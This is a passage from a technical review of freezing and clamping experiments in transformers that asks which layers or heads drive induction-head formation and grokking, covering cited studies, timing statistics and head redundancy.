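When $\alpha$ is frozen, the untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly over earlier tokens, so the label still receives a faint trace of its item. The second layer can amplify this trace, but needs more than ten times as long. An experimenter who stopped at time 5,000 would therefore record a failure and might wrongly conclude that the first layer has to learn. Testing a failure includes training for longer, especially when the loss is still falling slowly.

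The two freezes of $\gamma$ show that a change can be necessary for the transition without happening during it. Holding $\gamma$ at 0 prevents the transition. But $\gamma$ reaches 1 within about 100 time units, long before the loss drops, and freezing it from then on makes little difference. The output layer has to change early, so freezing it only shortly before the drop would not show that this change is necessary.

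In this model, the drop cannot occur without $\beta$, because nothing else can make the final item attend to the matching label. A deeper model might have another layer that could. The calculation also assumes that the question is always about the last pair, which makes the faint trace in the untrained first layer easier to use.

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports a related experiment that trained two-layer models with some layers frozen until step 300. It describes learning as top-down, where the model first learns the output associations, which then allow the query and key matrices to learn where to attend. Muşat and colleagues prove that, when there are many pairs, their three directions emerge in the corresponding order, first $\gamma$, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. If freezing an upper layer also stops the layers below it from learning, the transition may fail because those lower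 layers lack a training signal.

### Training one type of component

Complement freezes predate interest in transitions. Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, divided a transformer's weights into embeddings, attention and MLPs, and kept some of these groups at their random initial values throughout training. The embeddings include the output layer, which shares their weights.

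The table gives results for a Turkish–English translation model with 213 million weights and an English language model with 38 million. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, and higher is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.

| Trainable components | Translation (BLEU) | Language modelling (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.3 | 37.4 |
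| All except embeddings | 22.6 | 118.4 |
| All except attention | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| All except MLPs | 23.2 | 50.3 |
| Attention only | 21.5 | 209.3 |
| MLPs only | 20.8 | 157.3 |
| Embeddings only | 4.4 | 131.7 |

In translation, freezing attention alone lowered the score by 2.0 points, and freezing the MLPs alone lowered it by 1.1. Freezing both lowered it by 19.9. Bogoychev concludes that the two can largely stand in for each other. Someone who froze them only one at a time would have seen almost no effect and might have decided that neither needed to learn. Similarly, freezing a flagged layer by itself may do almost no harm even if the layer belongs to a group in which at least one member has to change.

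Taken alone, the double-freeze result could also be explained by too few trainable weights, since only 17% could still be trained. But when Bogoychev shrank the attention matrices and trained only those, the model reached 17.0 points with 6% of its weights trainable, compared with 23.4 when all of them were. Which weights were trainable evidently mattered more than how many, though the comparison is not exact because the shrunken model and the double-frozen one differ in shape.

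The result of a freezing test also depends on the model's width. When Bogoychev reduced the embedding size from 1,024 to 128, which also narrows the other components, training attention alone gave only 5.1 points instead of 21.5, while the fully trainable narrow model still reached 22.9. Someone who tested only the narrow model would have concluded that attention cannot learn translation by itself, the opposite of what the wide model suggests. Experimenters should therefore repeat a failed freezing test at a larger width before attributing the failure to the part they left trainable.

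The ranking of the components reverses in language modelling, where training only the embeddings works better than training only attention or only MLPs. Model size alone cannot explain the reversal, because a smaller translation model with 63 million weights gave the same ranking as the large one. Which part is sufficient therefore depends on the task, and a result for one transition may not carry over to another in the same architecture.

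Freezing also slowed training. The full translation model stopped improving after 19 passes through the data, while the models with only attention or only MLPs trainable took 36 and 37 passes, respectively. Bogoychev let every model train until it stopped improving. Stopping them all after 19 passes would have made part of this delay look like a loss of ability.

The effect of freezing a component also depends on the values it is frozen at. When Bogoychev replaced the random attention matrices with diagonal ones, which mostly pass their input through unchanged, freezing attention lowered the score by 4.9 points instead of 2.0. The rest of the network had apparently learned to use the random mixing. Similarly, a component frozen at partly trained values may be more useful to the other layers than one frozen at initialization.

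### Frozen attention weights can still form induction heads

A more recent study, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025), shows how much a layer's function can change while some of its weights stay fixed. Dong, Noci and colleagues froze the query and key matrices of every layer at random values and trained everything else. These matrices determine where a head attends, so one might expect freezing them to prevent the model from forming an induction head.

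It formed one anyway. On a retrieval task with up to 30 pairs of keys and values, a head in the first layer learned to attend to the previous token, and a head in the second layer picked out the correct value. The attention score between two positions with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ is proportional to

$$(W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j),$$

so the score can change when the vectors change, even though $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do not. The embeddings and lower layers can learn to supply vectors that produce a useful pattern.

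Dong and colleagues also built a model whose attention pattern is itself random and fixed, so the pattern cannot depend on the text. The table compares these models with an ordinary transformer and with one whose MLPs stay frozen. The k-hop task requires several retrieval steps in a row. In the memorization task, the model learns 262,144 random associations.

| Model | Retrieval | k-hop | Memorization | Trainable weights, memorization model |
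|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 790,400 |
| MLPs frozen | 100% | 99.89% | 19% | 394,880 |
| Queries and keys frozen | 97.01% | 96.73% | 69% | 724,352 |
| Fixed attention pattern | 11.24% | 48.58% | 67% | 724,736 |

The last two models have nearly the same number of trainable weights and do about equally well on memorization, so their large difference on retrieval comes from whether attention can depend on the input. An induction head needs attention that does, but it can form without training the query and key weights.

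The memorization results allow a rough correction for lost capacity. Freezing the MLPs left half the weights trainable. If each trainable weight stored as much information as in the ordinary model, the frozen model should have remembered about 50% of the associations, but it remembered 19%. With queries and keys frozen, the expected figure was 92% and the result was 69%. Both drops are larger than the loss of trainable weights alone would explain. The ordinary model learned every association and may have had room for more, in which case the expected figures should be higher and the shortfalls are even larger.

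Task difficulty also affects whether a freeze appears to cause failure. As Dong and colleagues added more pairs to the retrieval task, accuracy fell sooner with frozen queries and keys than in the ordinary model. A test at a single difficulty could therefore find either near-perfect accuracy or a clear deficit from the same freeze.

Adding layers does not always compensate for freezing them. When only the embeddings and output weights could learn, a two-layer model solved ten-digit addition perfectly, but accuracy fell to 23.53% with eight layers and 22.88% with sixteen. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the random layers, which make the vectors of different tokens increasingly alike. Because the deeper model fails when its frozen layers degrade the signal, its failure is poor evidence that abilities have to form in those layers.

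### Supplying components that have already learned

A complement freeze can also start from a finished model. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) studied models that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. It froze most of a trained model at its final values and retrained one type of component from random weights. MLPs and token embeddings learned without a plateau. Attention layers and positional embeddings, which tell the model where each token is, went through a plateau and then a sudden drop in loss, as in ordinary training. The drop came latest for positional embeddings, just before step 40,000.

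*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports matching results from the opposite test, in which a model starts with some of its final weights and the rest are retrained. The plateau disappeared when the model started with its final query and key weights, but not when it started with its final MLPs or embeddings. Learning the attention pattern therefore seems to be the slow step in these models.

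This result is compatible with the finding that frozen random queries and keys can still support an induction head, because the experiments differ in whether the rest of the network can learn. If everything else is frozen in its final state, only the attention weights can produce the right pattern, but if everything else can learn, the embeddings and lower layers can adapt to random attention weights. The abruptness may therefore normally come from learning in the query and key matrices, although other parts of the network could replace that learning if necessary.

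### A stalled loss with continued learning

All these conclusions depend on what the experimenter measures. Kumar (2026) shows in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* that freezing later layers can stop the loss from falling while the first layer keeps learning useful features. The result is for deep residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running sum as transformers do, but have no attention.

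Each network learns to imitate a second network whose output depends on only a few directions in the input. To see whether the learner has found these directions, Kumar computes

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(x_i)\,\nabla_x f(x_i)^\top,$$

where $\nabla_x f(x_i)$ is the slope of the learner's output with respect to its input. The leading eigenvectors of $G$ are the input directions that affect the output most. The alignment score compares them with the true directions and reports the worst match, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for perfect.

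The optimizer is a simplified version of Muon. It replaces every nonzero singular value of a weight matrix's gradient with 1, so singular values of 3 and 0.01 count equally. The length of a step depends on the number of nonzero singular values, not the gradient's size, so the weights can keep changing a lot at each step even when the loss has stopped falling.

Kumar froze every layer after the first in networks with 4 to 24 layers and averaged the loss over pairs of steps to remove a regular oscillation. The averaged loss stayed within 5% of its starting value in almost all runs, while the alignment score rose by 0.38 to 0.53. In 8-layer networks, letting the later layers train with smaller steps than the first layer lowered the loss by 8 to 14%. Freezing the later layers at step 500 stopped the loss from falling, and unfreezing them at that step made it start to fall.

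Freezing the later layers prevented the fall in loss, but the alignment score showed that the feature still formed. Only the loss result would therefore suggest that the later layers were needed. The experiment shows that the two measures can diverge, but it does not reproduce an abrupt transition, because the loss reductions are modest and gradual.

Even the claim about the loss depends on the optimizer. In a related experiment on partly trained networks, Kumar trained only the first layer. The loss fell with gradient descent or Adam, so the later layers did not have to change for it to improve. With large Muon-type steps, the loss stayed near a floor, which could wrongly suggest that they did. Repeating a failed freeze with a smaller step size or another optimizer can expose this mistake. Kumar also found that momentum and the approximation used in practical versions of Muon disrupted the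 combination of flat loss and rising alignment, and noted that results for transformers remain limited.

Retraining the output layer can reveal abilities that are not visible in the loss. In six of the networks with a single hidden layer, Kumar restricted the weights to the leading learned directions and then fitted a new output layer. The ordinary training loss was 5 to 11 times the loss after this refit. The restriction also changes the features slightly, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the old output layer. A similar check is useful when an induction transition fails. If some heads score highly for prefix matching but the loss has not dropped, the attention pattern has formed, and the freeze may only be keeping the model from using it.

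## What an earlier or later transition shows

A delayed transition is the most ambiguous outcome of a freeze, because all three views can explain it. On the race view, a slower rival may have taken over. On the necessity view, the flagged layer may have learned late, provided the freeze ended before the transition. On the signature view, the freeze may have slowed the whole network. Freezing any part of the network can slow learning, so a delay is evidence about the flagged layer only if it is longer than the delay in matched controls. Xu's gradient projection, for example, delayed grokking, but the experiment had no fair control for the choice of directions.

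Timing also depends on settings that aren't specific to any layer. Muşat and colleagues found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples that time.

### How much delay a freeze can cause

If an experimenter freezes an entire network for 1,000 steps and then resumes training exactly where it stopped, with the same optimizer state, data order and learning rate, the transition comes exactly 1,000 steps late. Freezing one layer for 1,000 steps will often delay the transition by less, because the other layers keep learning. It can also delay it by more, if the other layers adapt to the frozen weights and later have to readjust. Lost training time alone therefore can't explain a delay far longer than the freeze. Either the freeze changed the course of training, or the two runs differ by chance.

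Varying the length of the freeze gives more information than measuring a single delay. If the transition depends on the flagged layer, it cannot happen until that layer is unfrozen, so the delay keeps growing as the freeze gets longer. If another part of the network can produce the transition instead, the delay eventually stops growing. In the earlier model with two competing components, the network normally fits half the target at time 4.1. Freezing component A until time 1, 3 or 5 delays this to about 5.1, 7.1 or 8.9. A permanent freeze delays it only to 9.2, because component B then learns the target by itself.

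### A fall in rank that starts near the output

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, measured a statistic layer by layer and then froze single layers. The statistic describes a layer's output vectors, not its curvature, so the study tests flagging a layer and then freezing it, but does not test using curvature to flag the layer.

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each trained on eight tasks at once, from copying digits to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. A model counted as having learned a task once its accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. At each checkpoint, Billa collected the last layer's vectors for 200 examples of a task and computed their effective rank, called RankMe, with the same formula as for gradients.

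In the first 200 to 1,000 steps, the rank fell sharply for every task and then partly recovered. The models learned the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and remainders) only after the fall. For remainders, the rank dropped to about 2 at every model size. Billa suggests that this is the number of dimensions the task needs, since remainders can be arranged on a circle.

Rank fell furthest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and model size that Billa checked. On the remainders task, in a four-layer model, it fell to 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. These figures measure how far rank fell in each layer but not which layer fell first, so they don't establish that the collapse spreads from the top of the network downwards, as Billa describes it. Billa attributes the pattern to layers near the output receiving the strongest gradient, in which case it would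 partly reflect a layer's position.

Billa also tested whether five measures changed before the smallest model learned a hard task. The table covers the eight hard combinations of task and difficulty that this model learned.

| Measure | Changed before the task was learned | Quality of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | Clear fall and recovery |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 8 of 8 | Swings widely between checkpoints |
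| Effective rank of the gradient covariance | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Effective rank of the gradients for single examples | 3 of 8 | Usually too late |
| Local learning coefficient | No distinct event | Early peak, then steady decline |

On the remainders task, the largest Hessian eigenvalue ranged from 200 to 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps, so a flag based on a single checkpoint could easily be misleading. Billa computed this eigenvalue for each task but not for each layer.

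A score of 8 out of 8 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The rank fell within the first 1,000 steps for every task, and the model learned the earliest of the eight combinations at step 1,600. Any event in the first 1,000 steps would have scored 8 out of 8, including the end of learning rate warmup at step 1,000.

### Freezing one layer for the first 1,000 steps

Billa tested whether the layers near the output drive later learning by freezing one of the smallest model's two layers during steps 0 to 1,000. The table gives the step at which the model learned the hardest level of each hard task.

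| Task | Nothing frozen | Output layer frozen | Input layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 19,500 | 33,500 | 11,500 |
| Remainders | 16,000 | 16,500 | 18,500 |
| Two-digit multiplication | Not by 100,000 | 84,000 | Not by 100,000 |

Of the three tasks, only addition suggests that early learning matters more in the output layer than in the input layer. Freezing the output layer delayed addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. For remainders, freezing the input layer caused the longer delay, and the 500-step delay from freezing the output layer is no longer than the gap between two checkpoints. The model learned multiplication only when its output layer had been frozen.

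Freezing the output layer delayed all five easy tasks more than freezing the input layer did. But the model normally learns these tasks during the period when the layer was frozen or soon after it, and four of the five delays were shorter than the freeze, so lost training time could explain them. The five tasks also share one training run, so they aren't five independent tests.

When Billa repeated the experiment with another seed, both freezes delayed addition. A six-layer model also showed no consistent difference between layers. Billa concludes that the direction and size of the effect depend on the seed, and that the freezes are not reliable causal evidence for the pattern from the output downwards.

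The baseline is also uncertain, because Billa's main results give 7,500 steps instead of 19,500 for the same addition task in a model of the same size. Times for four of the five easy tasks differ between the two sets of results too, so the baselines probably come from different runs. One effect changes sign depending on the baseline.

| Baseline for addition | Shift with output layer frozen | Shift with input layer frozen |
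|---|---|---|
| 19,500 steps | +14,000 | −8,000 |
| 7,500 steps | +26,000 | +4,000 |

Compared with the lower baseline, both freezes delay addition, as in Billa's repeat with another seed. The run that took 19,500 steps is the better comparison if it used the same seed as the frozen runs. But the baselines differ by 12,000 steps, so the timing can change that much without any freeze. That difference is larger than the apparent speed-up and almost as large as the apparent delay.

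The timing of the freeze also makes its effect hard to interpret. The learning rate climbs to its peak over the same 1,000 steps, so the frozen layer made its first updates at nearly the full rate. A control could raise that layer's learning rate gradually after unfreezing. The freeze also may not have prevented the fall in rank, because a frozen layer's output can lose rank when its input does. A two-layer model has no matched control, since its only other layer is at a different depth.

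### How many runs a timing test needs

A short calculation shows how many runs it takes to tell a real shift from chance. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the transition time across seeds and $\delta$ the shift to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs in each arm (with and without the freeze) is about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

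With a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, detecting a shift of 1,000 steps takes about 35 runs per arm. Detecting a shift of 3,000 steps takes only about 4, because tripling the shift divides the required number by nine. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for such small samples, and a standard t-test would need five or six runs per arm.

The spread between seeds varies a lot from one setting to another, so an experimenter has to measure it with pilot runs. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) trained ten grokking configurations with five seeds each. The typical standard deviation was 8% of the mean transition time, or about 1,300 steps for a transition around step 16,000. The largest was 18%, in a configuration that only just grokked within the training budget. The spread was wider in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton,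 Khan and Khan, 2026), where one configuration trained with ten seeds had a mean of 21,900 steps and a standard deviation of 7,331, about a third of the mean.

Billa's two baseline runs for addition transition at 7,500 and 19,500 steps, which gives a standard deviation of about 8,500 steps, although an estimate from two runs is very rough. With that much variation, detecting a shift of 8,000 steps would take about 18 runs per arm, and each arm in the table has one.

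### Pairing runs that share a checkpoint

Forked runs can reduce the number needed. If some seeds are slow with or without the freeze, comparing each frozen run with its own twin removes that shared slowness. The standard deviation of the difference within a pair is

$$\sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the twins' transition times. With $\sigma = 1{,}500$ and $\rho = 0.8$, it is about 950 steps. About 7 pairs are then enough to detect a 1,000-step shift, or 10 with the correction for small samples. If the twins' times are uncorrelated, pairing has no advantage.

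Lin and Wang (2026) used this design in small networks without attention in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. They started ten branches from each full checkpoint, changed the weight decay in each by a different amount for 500 passes through the data, and then restored it. The shift is the branch's generalization time minus that of the unmodified run. They trained 239,260 branches in total from 70 runs.

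Early in the plateau before generalization, the shifts had no stable relation to the change in weight decay. More decay might speed up generalization from one starting point and delay it from another nearby. Later in the plateau, more decay consistently sped up generalization and less decay delayed it. In one run, this consistent pattern appeared around pass 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance.

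If short freezes act like Lin and Wang's changes to weight decay, an early freeze could shift the transition in a direction that reveals little about the frozen layer. This risk may be greatest at the very start of training, which is when Billa froze layers. The comparison is uncertain because Lin and Wang didn't freeze anything, and for two of their three tasks they kept only runs with a long plateau and a clean jump. An experimenter can check by freezing the same layer at several points in training and for several lengths of time. A single shift is stronger evidence about the layer if longer freezes consistently produce larger shifts.

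Even a perfect fork is sensitive to tiny changes. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10, running each of 300 seeds once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds the results. Yet the outcome changed for 49 seeds, with 21 grokking only with one thread and 28 only with four. The total number of runs that grokked was similar, at 74 with one thread and 81 with four.

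If rounding has no consistent effect, each of those 49 seeds is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would occur by chance 39% of the time. In an earlier comparison of fewer runs, changing the thread count appeared to cut the rate of grokking from 95% to 55%, but the effect disappeared once Ootani paired the runs by seed.

Ootani measured only whether the model grokked, but the same check works for timing. The experimenter can fork a run without freezing anything, change only the rounding, and record how far the transition moves. The shift from a freeze has to be consistent across pairs of runs and distinguishable from the shifts caused by rounding alone. All runs should also use the same hardware and thread count.

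### Runs that never reach the transition

Some runs won't make the transition before training stops. Statisticians call such runs *censored*, meaning the transition time is unknown but later than the last step. Leaving them out of the analysis can hide a real delay.

Suppose four ordinary runs make the transition after 30,000, 40,000, 45,000 and 48,000 steps, and a freeze delays each transition by 6,000 steps. If training stops at 50,000 steps, only the first two frozen runs make the transition, at 36,000 and 46,000. The average over successful runs is 40,750 without the freeze and 41,000 with it, so the 6,000-step delay looks like a 250-step delay.

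One solution is to count each unfinished run as if it had made the transition at the last step. The *restricted mean* of the transition times $T_i$, for a budget of $B$ steps, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(T_i, B).$$

In the example, it is 40,750 steps without the freeze and 45,500 with the freeze. The difference of 4,750 steps is still smaller than the true delay, because two of the frozen runs had not made the transition by step 50,000. Plotting the share of runs that have not yet made the transition at each step shows the same information without reducing it to one number.

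Hampton and colleagues use the restricted mean to compare ordinary grokking transformers with a modified version that, among other changes, keeps every vector in the residual stream at length 1. Only 8 of 25 ordinary one-layer runs generalized within 50,000 steps. Those 8 took 37,350 steps on average, but the restricted mean over all 25 runs was 45,952 steps. All 25 modified runs generalized, after 768 steps on average. The paired difference was 45,184 steps, with a 95% interval from 39,480 to 49,128.

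Billa's multiplication result is also censored, because the ordinary model had not learned the task by step 100,000. The model with a frozen output layer had learned it by step 84,000, so the speed-up is at least about 16,000 steps. That is larger than the delay on the addition task that first drew attention to that layer. With one run per condition, neither the speed-up nor the delay is reliable.

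The result can also depend on how the transition time is defined. In Billa's runs, the average log-probability of the correct answer completed half its total rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. A freeze could shift one of these times without shifting the other. Some runs also later lose the ability. Hampton and colleagues' modified two-layer models reached 95% test accuracy much earlier than the ordinary ones, but only 20 of 25 were still above that level at the end of training, compared with 23 of 25 ordinary models. Before comparing the arms, the experimenter should therefore fix the measure, the threshold and how long a run must stay above it.

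### Supplying the previous-token step

An experiment can also do the opposite of freezing and supply something the model normally has to learn, as clamping does. If the transition then comes earlier, learning that thing probably took up some of the time before the transition in normal training.

Olsson and colleagues' altered attention heads, which they call *smeared keys*, do this for induction heads. An attention head compares the current position's query with the keys of earlier positions. In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at "Lovelace" contains no trace of the "Ada" before it. Olsson and colleagues replaced the key $k_j$ at position $j$ by a mixture

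$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is one trainable number per head and $\sigma$ here is a function that keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. At a mixing weight of 0.1, 90% of the key at "Lovelace" comes from "Ada". A later "Ada" can then find the position directly, without a previous-token head in a lower layer.

They made their predictions in advance. If induction heads produce most of the gain from long context, that gain should now appear in one-layer models and perhaps come earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads are one of several major causes, part of the gain should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction.

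The result is good evidence that the previous-token step normally delays the transition. It is weaker evidence about layers, because the change gives every head in every layer the same shortcut. The test also lacks a control with an equally large but unhelpful change, such as mixing in the key from several tokens earlier. Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence weak for large models, where the change made less difference and other mechanisms may contribute.

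### Installing task structure in a grokking model

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) does include such controls in a test of grokking. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and added a second loss, which is lower when the model gives similar internal vectors to examples in the same group and dissimilar vectors to examples in different groups. Grouping examples by their sum gives the model the structure that the task requires. Howe also grouped them by their difference, $(a-b) \bmod 97$, or at random. All three versions use the same form of loss and similar group sizes.

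The added loss also makes the weights two to three times as large in total, and larger weights can slow grokking. Another control therefore left out the added loss and rescaled the weights at every step to match their size in a run grouped by sum. The last column compares each run with an ordinary run from the same seed, so values below 1 mean faster generalization. Runs that never generalized count as taking the full 50,000 steps.

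| Training | Runs that generalized | Median relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by sum, weak | 8 of 10 | 1.17 |
| Grouped by sum, medium | 6 of 10 | 1.22 |
| Grouped by sum, strong | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Grouped by difference | 14 of 15 | 1.25 |
| Grouped at random | 0 of 20 | at least 2.2 |
| Matched weight size, no added loss | 0 of 15 | at least 2.2 |

The clearest result is that random groups prevented generalization within the budget. The speed-up from the correct groups is much less certain. The fastest run with them took 2,000 steps instead of 5,500, but even at the strongest setting only six of ten seeds were faster than their twins. If each seed were equally likely to be faster or slower, six or more would be faster 38% of the time.

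Howe then held the total size of the weights at a low constant value while keeping the correct groups. All ten runs generalized, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. The limit on weight size could produce this speed-up by itself, because a follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), found that ordinary training with the same limit was just as fast. The task structure mattered when the weights were larger. At those sizes, every 10 units of weight size slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, but slowed training with the correct groups by a factor of only 1.22.

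Another experiment in the follow-up gives better evidence that structure shortens the delay. It grouped only pairs such as (3, 8) and (8, 3). These pairs have the same sum, so the added loss gives the model part of the task's structure without using the answers. All 15 runs generalized, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. Their weights still grew to almost twice the usual size, so smaller weights cannot explain the speed-up.

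The follow-up also varied when the model received the structure, using groups based on the sum. Applying the added loss only during the first 2,000 steps gave a median speed-up of 2.7 times, compared with 2.1 times for applying it only during the next 2,000 steps and 1.25 times for applying it throughout training. All ten runs generalized with either short window, but only eight did when the loss stayed on throughout. The two short windows are equally long, so the difference suggests that applying the loss earlier helps more, although Howe notes that some seeds did not follow this pattern.

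None of these experiments identifies a layer, because the added loss acts on the final vector of a one-layer model and its gradient reaches all the weights that produce that vector. In a deeper model, an experimenter could apply the loss to the output of the flagged layer and, as a control, to the output of an unflagged one. The added gradient would still reach every layer below, so the experimenter would also have to freeze those layers or block the gradient from reaching them.

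## What a transition in another layer or head shows

A transition can still happen when a flagged part is frozen, because the rest of the network can produce it in three ways. In relocation, another part learns the function because the flagged part can't. In redundancy, several parts learn the function even in an ordinary run, and the others are enough without the flagged part. The model can also reach the same loss with a different algorithm, without any other part taking over the flagged part's function. Of the three, only relocation fits the race view.

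### What to measure in both runs

The experimenter can't distinguish these cases from the frozen run alone and has to compare it with an otherwise identical unfrozen run. In the invented example below, head A is the flagged head and head B is another head in the same layer. Induction strength ranges from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. All values are from after the transition.

| | Relocation | Redundancy | Different algorithm |
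|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the frozen run | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Strength of B in the ordinary run | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Strength of B in the frozen run | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy of the ordinary run after removing A | 55% | 98% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the frozen run after removing B | 55% | 55% | 99% |

Accuracy is the same in all three frozen runs, but B's strength distinguishes them. With relocation, B becomes stronger under the freeze than in the ordinary run. With redundancy, B is equally strong in both. With a different algorithm, B stays weak and the frozen model doesn't depend on it.

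The experimenter should also measure every head at the checkpoint where the two runs fork. If B is already strong there, its later strength is not a response to the freeze. Removing heads as well as scoring their attention is useful, because a head can attend to the right token and still contribute little to the output.

Some heads in deeper models are *backup heads*, which contribute more as soon as another head's output disappears, without any further training. Removing A from the ordinary run may therefore do little harm even though the model normally relies on A. To detect this, the experimenter can record B's output at one checkpoint with and without A. B is acting as a backup if its output changes, and was already contributing if it doesn't.

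### Eight heads that can each learn the task

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* tests directly whether other heads can take over. The model sees two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from one of the same two classes. It has to output that class's label. The labels are random in each sequence, so the model can't memorize them. With 50 classes and five labels, there are 78,400 different training sequences. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, and no MLPs.

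The model first reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence. After an abrupt transition, it reached 99.99%. Head 3 of the second layer became an induction head first and ended up the strongest, but the other seven heads also developed some induction behaviour.

The experimenters then removed second-layer heads from the finished model. Accuracy was 98% with only Head 3 left, 75% with only Head 2, and about 65% with only Head 5. But removing only Head 3 also left accuracy at about 98%, so the finished model is redundant. The other seven heads can't be backups in the sense above, because heads in the same layer work in parallel and removing one does not change the input of the others.

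This redundancy would make a freeze of Head 3 hard to interpret, because the other heads form anyway. They can also learn more than they normally do. In a further experiment, the experimenters trained the model eight times from the same initial weights, each time keeping only one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training. All eight models reached near-perfect accuracy, although the transition came later than in the full model. Head 2 alone reached 75% accuracy in the finished full model, but it learned the whole task when trained as the only second-layer head.

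Some of that gain may come from the rest of the network. Heads that train together can adapt to each other, so removing seven of them after training may make the eighth look less capable than it is. In the single-head runs, the first layer and the output weights could also adapt to the one remaining head.

Removing seven heads is also harsher than freezing one. A variant of the clamping experiments, closer to a freeze, held one second-layer head's attention constant at equal weight on the two labels and left the other heads free to learn. The clamped head could not tell the labels apart, and the model learned the task using the other heads, after the usual plateau and sudden drop.

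### Do the heads compete or help each other?

The other heads can learn the task, but this does not show that Head 3 held them back, and the evidence on whether it did is mixed. Head 3 was also the fastest to learn on its own, which supports the idea of a race between heads. Across five random initializations, heads that learned faster on their own tended to be stronger in the full model, but this correlation was weaker than the one between a head's strength and its accuracy.

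The order of the remaining heads fits less well. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model but the third slowest on its own. When the experimenters trained Head 3 with any one other head, the loss fell almost as early as with all eight. These results suggest that Head 3 may help other heads learn sooner, possibly because all second-layer heads read from the same first layer. Once previous-token heads have formed for Head 3, the others can use them too. In the toy model of competition, the two components shared only the error, so neither could help the other in this way.

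The experimenters also checked whether the later heads learn to correct Head 3's mistakes, which they should do if they learn from whatever error Head 3 leaves. On its own, Head 3 got 1,553 of the 78,400 sequences wrong. Head 5 got 56% of those right, compared with 65% of all sequences, so it had not specialized in them. These sequences seem to be hard for every head.

However, the heads showed signs of specialization in copying. When the experimenters gave each head perfect attention, Head 3's few remaining errors fell mostly on two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 copied those two almost without error. The experimenters consider the question open. In a freezing experiment, the head that takes over may therefore not be the second strongest in the ordinary run, and how fast each head learns alone may not predict which one takes over.

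### Which part of a circuit moves

An induction circuit has several parts, and an intervention may move only one of them. The clamping runs in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* identify three subcircuits that the model has to learn:

- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The induction head matches the current item to that copied information.
- The induction head copies the label to the output.

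The experimenters supplied some of these functions from the start of training and let the model learn the others. They used Head 3 as the only induction head.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
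| First layer and copying | Matching | Almost smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Supplying only the first layer's attention pattern, without the copying forward, didn't change the curve much. The model learned each subcircuit more or less smoothly when the other two were in place. The abrupt drop appeared only when it had to learn at least two together.

The study explains this with a small model whose output is a product of three quantities that all start near zero. Moving all three a distance $\epsilon$ away from zero lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^3$. If one already has its final value, moving the other two lowers the loss in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, these factors are 0.001 and 0.01, so training takes longer to leave the plateau when all three start near zero.

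The abruptness is therefore a property of the combined subcircuits, not of any one of them. If freezing causes a different head to do the matching, the previous-token step may stay where it was. This could be checked with a test from the study, in which the experimenters removed groups of first-layer heads while preserving either the second layer's attention patterns or the content that it copies. In the first layer, Heads 1, 2 and 5 attend to the previous token.

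| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns preserved | Accuracy with copied content preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Heads 1, 2 and 5 thus mainly determine where the second layer attends, and the other five mainly affect what it copies. Repeating the test after a freeze would show whether the new induction head depends on the same first-layer heads as the old one. If it does, only the matching and copying have moved to the new head.

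The training data determine which subcircuit takes longest to learn. Adding image classes slowed only how fast the model learned matching, and adding labels slowed only how fast it learned copying. A statistic that responds to whatever is still changing could therefore flag different weights on different data, even if the model always forms the same circuit.

### The same loss from a different algorithm

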